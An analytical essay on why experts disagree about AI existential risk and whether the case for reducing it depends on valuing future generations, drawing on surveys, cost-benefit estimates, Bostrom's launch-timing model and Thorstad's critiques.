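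Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" is only weakly related to concern about AI risk. Its correlation with thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation).

Even a strong correlation between familiarity with AI safety and worry about AI could arise in several ways. Reading about AI safety may make people worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it. A person's job can affect both, since safety researchers have to know the terms and usually enter the field because they are concerned.

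About 25 participants knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, and 15% of them thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The seven safety researchers could account for some of this difference, but not most of it. Their average answer was 1.29, so none of them can have agreed. Even if all seven were among the 25, removing them would raise the 15% only to just over 20%.

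Field's reading experiment was a more direct test of whether information changes minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, which the survey software assigned at random:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the worries about alignment
- a warning about several technologies by Bill Joy, a computer scientist
- a vivid account of the near future of AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
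- a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk, for comparison

Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Concern rose slightly, but no text had a statistically significant effect.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each text. They also read for less than five minutes, which is too short to learn the research well. Gates spent much longer with each person, and when Gates contacted the interviewees five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But these were self-reports, and Gates had no comparison group.

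The larger studies are also evidence against the idea that ignorance is the main cause of scepticism. In Gates's interviews, 30 of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment, and those who had heard of it were only slightly more likely to accept the argument. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median probability as everyone else. So teaching AI researchers the vocabulary of AI safety might improve the debate without ending the disagreement.

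Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as catastrophic risk. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about it, one participant said people think it comes from "rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another thought the most pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically. Someone with either view might be very worried about AI and still agree that the risks are overstated, if they took the statement to mean narrow AI risk.

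### When the two sides argued it out

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to work out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

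The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. After long discussions, neither group had moved far towards the other. Rosenberg and colleagues did not think this was because participants had failed to engage with or understand each other's arguments.

They also asked participants to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. On average, learning the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The disagreement was therefore mostly about the longer run, and perhaps about how much evidence someone should demand before predicting an event with no precedent.

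The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause one of these at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The gap had halved in percentage points, and the concerned group's estimate was now a third higher than the sceptics', down from more than 160 times as high.

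The question covered both a longer period and a wider set of outcomes, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The agreement also doesn't mean that the sceptics expected an existential catastrophe, because a population can fall sharply and recover. But someone who dismisses the chance of an AI catastrophe this century may still think AI is likely to do great harm eventually, so whether they count as a sceptic depends on which period and outcomes they are asked about.

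### Two research communities

Researchers who study the harms of AI also disagree about which harms to prioritize. Those in AI safety often put existential risk first, while those in AI ethics concentrate on fairness, accountability and the people whom AI systems already hurt.

Suppose a company's hiring program rejects well-qualified women. A safety researcher might say its designers gave it the wrong objective, since it learned to choose people who resemble past employees. An ethics researcher might ask why the company hired so few women before, who decided to automate the choice, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. Both could be right, but the safety researcher would more naturally worry about more powerful systems with the wrong objective, and the ethics researcher about the institutions that use AI now.

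Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used lists of keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified each selected paper, and each author who wrote at least two of them, by the keywords that appeared.

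In Roytburg and Miller's analysis, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about half, since the two communities are similar in size. Authors in different communities were also harder to connect through shared co-authors. A chain of up to five steps linked 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when the community labels were shuffled at random.

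The 83.1% figure makes the division look cleaner than it is. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of the authors in their network as mixed because those authors' papers contained keywords from both fields. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to give 83.1% only if everyone in the collaborations counted was assigned to one side or the other. The analysis must therefore have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

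Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people hold the safety and ethics communities together. They found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two, but the figure was almost as high, at 86.4%, when they shuffled the labels. Most research networks depend on a few prolific people, so this is weak evidence about a rift between safety and ethics.

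Roytburg and Miller trace the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers to two complaints. Critics of AI safety say that its focus on unlikely future disasters draws money and talent away from helping people who are suffering now. Critics of AI ethics say that engineers can't easily turn demands for justice or inclusion into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller did not test whether these complaints keep the researchers apart. Researchers may also write papers together because they study the same thing, as heart surgeons do.

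The separation also affects surveys. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that AI Impacts had not recruited from FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers there may worry more about present harms than those at general machine-learning conferences. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts uses.

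Different groups of experts can give very different impressions of the field. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that only 33% of the practitioners it surveyed viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. Inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns in both surveys. In a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, most respondents said the major risks lie in how people might use AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

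It is hard to tell how much a researcher's training matters. Gates's interviewees who worked on computer vision or language were less likely than average to accept the alignment argument. But the results for deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, depended on how Gates's team identified people's fields. Fewer than half of the deep learning researchers accepted the argument when the team used what people said in the interview, but 65% did when it used their websites and Google Scholar profiles.

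In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, while others said that nobody knew enough to give an estimate. The highest figures, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. They may have persuaded one another or reached the same conclusion independently.

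## Does the case for reducing AI risk depend on valuing the far future?

Svenska Dagbladet asked its Nordic experts about the years before 2050. Most people alive today should still be alive in 2050, so anyone who thinks a catastrophe before then is reasonably likely has a personal reason to prevent it, whatever they think about distant generations.

### The argument from people now alive

A 23-year-old man in Britain, writing under a pseudonym on an online forum, estimated his own chance of being killed by AI. He combined a forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, an estimate that its arrival would bring a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe, and British mortality tables. He calculated that he had a 3.7% chance of being killed by AI by 2052 and a 5.3% chance of dying from any other cause. If he died by then, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause (3.7 ÷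 9).

The 41% is less informative than it seems. One reader noticed that the sum included some futures in which the author had already died of something else, which inflates it slightly. The author also counted every existential catastrophe as fatal, though some would leave him alive. The same reader objected that a bus is more likely than Alzheimer's disease to kill someone young, yet this gives a young man no reason to care more about buses. The 3.7% is more useful, and it is large enough for the author's purpose, which was to show that people could care about the problem for the sake of their friends and family. He did not claim that a selfish person should work on AI safety, since one person can hardly change the risk.

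The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that the controversial part of the case is the factual claim that AI may well kill everyone within a few decades. Suppose someone checking a bednet programme discovered a new malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity in that time. She would have to convince people that the parasite was real, but not to adopt a particular philosophy.

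The argument does require the danger to come soon. If AI could not threaten anyone until 2150, nobody alive today would have a selfish reason to worry about it. *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from thinking powerful AI is far off. People first say that AI wouldn't kill humans, but later reveal that they don't expect powerful AI in their lifetimes. This is an impression from conversations, but many participants in Field's survey also thought artificial general intelligence too distant to worry about.

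Future generations matter most to the argument when we compare a disaster that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone. Yglesias borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which one nuclear war kills 99.9% of humanity and another kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would leave eight million survivors. (Yglesias's column says 70 million, which is closer to what a war that killed 99% would leave.) If only people now alive count, the second war is about 0.1% worse than the first. For a longtermist, the second could be thousands of times worse, because the eight million survivors of the first might rebuild civilisation and have descendants long into the future.

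Someone can also think AI risk is important without making it their top priority. Yglesias reports that Eli Lifland, who tested arguments like these, concluded that reducing existential risk is the priority only if future people count. Yglesias replies that ranking causes is partly artificial. He says he already does nearly everything he can about AI risk by writing an occasional column on it, and he can still give a tenth of his subscription revenue to global health charities. Unlike him, a graduate choosing a career or a donor with a fixed sum to give has to choose between causes, and how much the far future matters may decide which one comes first.

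### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Another forum writer once argued that reducing existential risk could be justified without longtermism, and later retracted part of this claim. Extinction kills people now alive, but the other kinds of existential catastrophe, such as the lock-in of bad values, are defined by what humanity could have become. The writer would also count stagnation among these, and concluded that preventing existential catastrophe is inherently a longtermist aim.

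However, people can want to prevent an existential catastrophe for reasons that aren't part of its definition. Governments list old buildings because of their history, but a tenant would put out a fire in one even if its history bored them. Similarly, many existential catastrophes would hurt people who have never thought about humanity's potential.

Suppose a dictator uses AI to take permanent control of the world next year, and this makes life half as good for everyone now alive. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, they lose the equivalent of 160 billion years of life (8 billion × 40 × 0.5). In an extinction, they would lose 320 billion. By this measure, the dictatorship is half as bad as extinction. That is easily bad enough to justify a great deal of work to prevent it, even without counting anyone born in the future.

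If technology stagnated at today's level, by contrast, people now alive would miss some cures and conveniences, but most of the loss would fall on people born later. The same could be true of a society whose members live comfortably while AI systems gradually take over its decisions. The forum writer's argument is strongest for cases like these, where life remains good for everyone in a position to object.

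Ordinary concern also gives little reason to care whether a bad outcome is permanent. If the dictator's regime could last either 80 years or forever, nearly everyone now alive would be dead before the difference mattered. A longtermist would consider the regime's duration the most important fact about it, and might spend heavily on ways for later generations to escape.

Few people are completely indifferent to what happens after their deaths. A commenter pointed out that most of the projects longtermists support require caring only about grandchildren or great-grandchildren. The rest might require caring about the next thousand years, and nobody knows how to plan beyond that. A person can therefore oppose a lasting dictatorship for fairly common reasons, without thinking that concern for the next million years should decide what we do today.

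### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They use cost-benefit analysis, the method American agencies already apply to car safety and pollution.

The method puts a price on reducing the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. In 2021 the Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

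Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people. They calculate as follows:

1. A set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.
2. The measures would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
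3. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Among 330 million Americans, the measures would save at least 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the measures cost.

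These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, in which case the benefits are more than five times the costs. If they also use the Department of Transportation's main figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The argument depends most on its second step, which has the least support. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a global catastrophe from these three sources at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. A fall of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk. To make this plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that might be ours. They judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which explains what the 0.1 means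 but gives no evidence that it is right.

The calculation also covers the whole set of measures, and most of the money goes to protection against pandemics. That part would pay for itself even if it only prevented outbreaks about as bad as Covid-19. This justification doesn't apply to AI safety, but on the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety spending would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000 (0.1 percentage points × 10 ÷ 646).

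Stanford economist Jones (2025) arrives at far larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average person's share of a year's output. In most versions of his model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output every year on reducing AI risk is justified without placing any value on future generations.

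In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, 1% is $300 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion would be spread over a decade. The figures differ so much partly because Jones asks how much protection would be worth buying, whereas Shulman and Thornley price a list of existing proposals. Jones's answer depends on how effective the spending is, and nobody has yet shown how to spend $300 billion a year on AI safety usefully.

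### When longtermism would justify more

Longtermism starts to matter once a government has funded everything that passes this test. Shulman and Thornley mention refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people now alive, so they look like poor value in an ordinary analysis, but they could save humanity's future. A government that considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad might also build underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to avoid technologies that carried even a tiny risk. It could raise the money by cutting pensions, medical care and parks.

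Voters would not put up with this for long, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should not attempt it. They also doubt that it would make humanity much safer, because measures against the same danger overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. The expensive measures that only a longtermist would fund come after all the cheap ones, so less risk is left for them to remove.

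Governments could still pay for some refuges if their citizens wanted them. People care about wilderness they will never visit, and some American agencies already count what the public would pay to uphold its moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of later generations, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Such concern may be easy to increase. In one survey, the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to think about the long term.

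Critics of the chapter reply that people can have other reasons for treating extinction as special. On many moral views, it would be terrible for one generation to end everything earlier generations built, which is a concern about the past as much as the future.

A larger difficulty, specific to AI, is that the best measures may be expensive. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion that longtermism would add little depends on the best measures being cheap. Research grants are cheap, but slowing down AI development, as Christiano now recommends, could deprive people of a great deal of medicine and income. If slowing down reduces the risk much more than research does, longtermists and non-longtermists might disagree about the measure that matters most.

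### Eight billion people and ten billion dollars

The cost per life saved depends heavily on how much a programme lowers the risk. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion, extinction would kill all eight billion people now alive, and only their lives count. If the programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it saves eight million expected lives at $1,250 each. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves 8,000 expected lives at $1.25 million each.

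Two standards of comparison are the cost of saving a life with bednets, which is about $4,000 by the figures Greaves and MacAskill use, and the lowest American value of a statistical life, which is $7 million.

| Fall in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cheaper than bednets? | Below $7 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1 percentage points) | 8,000,000 | $1,250 | Yes | Yes |
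| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $12,500 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | $1.25 million | No | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 800 | $12.5 million | No | No |

The programme costs less per life saved than bednets only if it lowers the risk by at least one in 3,200, but it costs less than $7 million per life saved if it lowers the risk by more than about one in 5.6 million. Counting only Americans, as an American agency normally would, raises that second threshold to about one in 230,000. A government protecting its own citizens can therefore justify the programme far more easily than a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. So public spending on AI safety can be justified without longtermism even where prioritising AI safety for charitable donations cannot.

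The effect of the spending on the risk is the least certain number in the argument. If Greaves and MacAskill's guess about it is right and holds for larger sums, the programme falls in the second row of the table when the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and does better than bednets when the risk is 5%. Someone who is sure AI is dangerous but doubts anyone knows how to make it safer should expect much worse value than this.

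One forum writer holds roughly that combination of views. The writer puts the chance that AI causes extinction within 30 years at 1% to 5%, and says this would be enough to motivate a longtermist to work on it. The writer then imagines a career that lowers the risk from 2% to 1.9999%. That reduction of one in a million is equivalent to averting 8,000 deaths, and the writer expects they could do as much good in other ways.

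This comparison is less favourable to other careers than the writer suggests. Saving 8,000 lives with bednets would cost $32 million, and few people could give that much. But the writer has other reasons for favouring those careers. Technical safety work may have increased the danger, since some of the methods that made chatbots better behaved also helped start the investment boom. The writer also wants to help the poor in particular, and would consider a life spent on useless work wasted.

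A longtermist may not share the last two concerns but should take the first very seriously. If safety research makes extinction more likely, it harms future generations too, and the more value we place on them, the worse the mistake is. Longtermism can justify pursuing a tiny reduction in risk, but it doesn't help us determine whether a particular project reduces the risk or raises it.

### The cost of delay

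Advanced AI might also save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch AI far more capable than humans if only the interests of existing people count, an assumption philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligent AI could cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so some people might die because its launch was delayed.

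In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years. If a successful launch could extend average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33% (1 − 40 ÷ 60).

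Bostrom does not conclude that humanity should accept a 97% risk. The model allows only two choices, launching now or never, and in reality people could wait while researchers make AI safer. A second model lets them choose when to launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and let *r* measure how fast safety work reduces the risk. Waiting raises life expectancy until the risk has fallen to

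(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. The formula gives these results for other rates of progress:

| Risk removed each year | Best risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
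| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and progress in reducing it is slow but steady. If progress is very slow, waiting is pointless because people die faster than the risk falls, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary.

The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. A yearly rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths among eight billion people, but the actual number is 62 million (170,000 a day), or about 0.8%. The model spreads deaths evenly, while most come late in life. If the rate is 0.8% and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 19%. This correction is rough because the rate would rise as today's population aged, but the wait from a starting risk of 20% would still be years, not months.

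Several of Bostrom's other assumptions also affect how long a delay is best. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Allowing for this caution lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better quality of life after the launch shortens it. The best launch date is generally earlier for the old and sick than for the young and healthy. Some people would give up their own chance of a longer life to protect their grandchildren, though others would take a risk to save their parents.

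Bostrom's conclusion is milder than readers might expect from the 97% figure. He expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he would move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm, such as driving the work into secret military programmes. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

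Häggström calls the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he worries that a race towards superintelligence may kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom's reasoning implies that Häggström, at 58, has more to gain from an early launch than most people. The two may disagree less about ethics than about how likely a launch is to go wrong and how much a delay would reduce that risk.

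In earlier models, the possible benefits of AI could make quite large risks seem acceptable. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A better safety technique might then lead them to launch AGI while the remaining risk was still too high for everyone else. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) extended an economic model of this choice to include pausing and economic growth from sources other than AI. Both additions weakened the case for accepting a high risk.

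A longtermist could favour a much longer delay than someone who counts only people now alive. If successful AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths in a year, a one-year delay means that 0.8% of the present population die who would otherwise have lived. Someone who counts only those lives would find the delay worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. For a longtermist who considers extinction a thousand times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, a reduction of about 0.0008 points would be enough.

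If Bostrom is right about what AI could do for existing people, they could live long enough to see some of the far future themselves, which would bring the two outlooks closer together on other questions. Someone who expects to die in 40 years has little reason to care whether a dictatorship or a period of stagnation lasts 80 years or forever, but someone who could live for 1,400 years has a strong reason to care.

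### Does a higher risk make the far future more important?

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a more dangerous world can make protecting humanity's long future less valuable, although the reverse seems natural. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long, so surviving this century is worth less than longtermists suppose.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction in every century, including this one. The expected number of centuries humanity will survive is then 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Completely removing this century's risk would raise that number to 5. If the risk is instead 1% a century, the expected number is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, and removing this century's risk would raise it to 100, which is also a gain of one century.

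If the risk stays high every century, the expected number of future lives is far smaller than the numbers used in the case for longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate of the future is 10¹⁴ lives over a million years, or ten billion lives a century. With a 20% risk every century, the expected number falls to about 40 billion, 2,500 times fewer. Removing this century's risk would add ten billion expected future lives. It would also save 1.6 billion expected lives among people now alive (20% of eight billion). The far future therefore still adds to the case for reducing the risk, but by a factor of about six rather than thousands or millions.

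The result changes if the danger is temporary, an assumption Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. Humanity would then survive for an expected 8,000 centuries. Removing this century's risk would raise that to 10,000, because humanity will probably last a very long time if it gets through the present danger. In *High risk low reward*, an outline of the same argument, Thorstad says the hypothesis is the best way to combine a high estimate of the risk with an astronomical value for reducing it, but that the evidence for it is weak.

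AI may be the best reason to believe the hypothesis. Bostrom suggests an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars, counter new bioweapons and advise on decisions that affect the whole world. If it could keep the risk low permanently, surviving the arrival of AI would matter far more than surviving an ordinary dangerous century. But AI could also create new dangers, and a risk of 0.01% a century is extremely low. Even a permanent risk of 1% a century would cut the gain in the last example from 2,000 centuries to 20.

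Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting three common mistakes in longtermist calculations further lowers the value of reducing risk, perhaps by enough to threaten the case for doing so. His criticisms mainly concern how much longtermism adds to that value. They don't weaken a case that counts only people now alive, because that case already excludes later centuries.

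### Which work each outlook would put first

Valuing the far future often changes how much someone would pay for a project more than whether they would support it. The table compares the priorities of a person who cares only about people alive today with those of a longtermist who expects humanity to last a long time if it survives the arrival of AI.

| Work | Counting only people now alive | Longtermist |
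|---|---|---|
| Research and testing to prevent an AI takeover | High priority if the danger is near and the work is effective | High priority |
| Detecting and stopping engineered pandemics | High priority | High priority |
| Preventing an AI-assisted dictatorship | High priority, because they would live under it | Higher still if the regime could be permanent |
| Preventing nuclear war | High priority | Lower priority than AI or pandemics |
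| A long delay to remove a small remaining risk | Often not worthwhile if AI could save many lives | Potentially a top priority |
| Refuges for rebuilding civilisation | Low priority | High priority |
| Preventing comfortable stagnation or lock-in | Low priority unless lives become very long | High priority |

Nuclear war is the clearest case where ordinary concern for people alive today justifies more effort than longtermism does. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only about 0.1%. Someone concerned about deaths among people alive today will care about the whole 5%. A longtermist with the same budget might shift some of it to AI, though a nuclear war could also leave the survivors less able to handle other dangers.

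Refuges don't always deserve the lowest priority, even for people who give no special weight to the far future. A remote island country that prepared to feed itself and close its borders in a pandemic would be protecting its whole population, and its people would pay for that protection for their own sake. Bunkers for a few hundred people chosen to restart civilisation would lack that support, so longtermists would probably have to pay for them.

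Much of the philosophical work Wei Dai wants belongs in the last row of the table. People in a prosperous society might never notice that it had made a permanent moral mistake, so they would have little reason to pay for research to prevent one.

Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to press governments to spend more than citizens' own interests and moral commitments justify. People who suspect that longtermists would sacrifice the present generation once in power may reject even projects that would save their own lives. Longtermists can still try to persuade the public to care more about later generations, and then ask governments to fund what the public has come to want.
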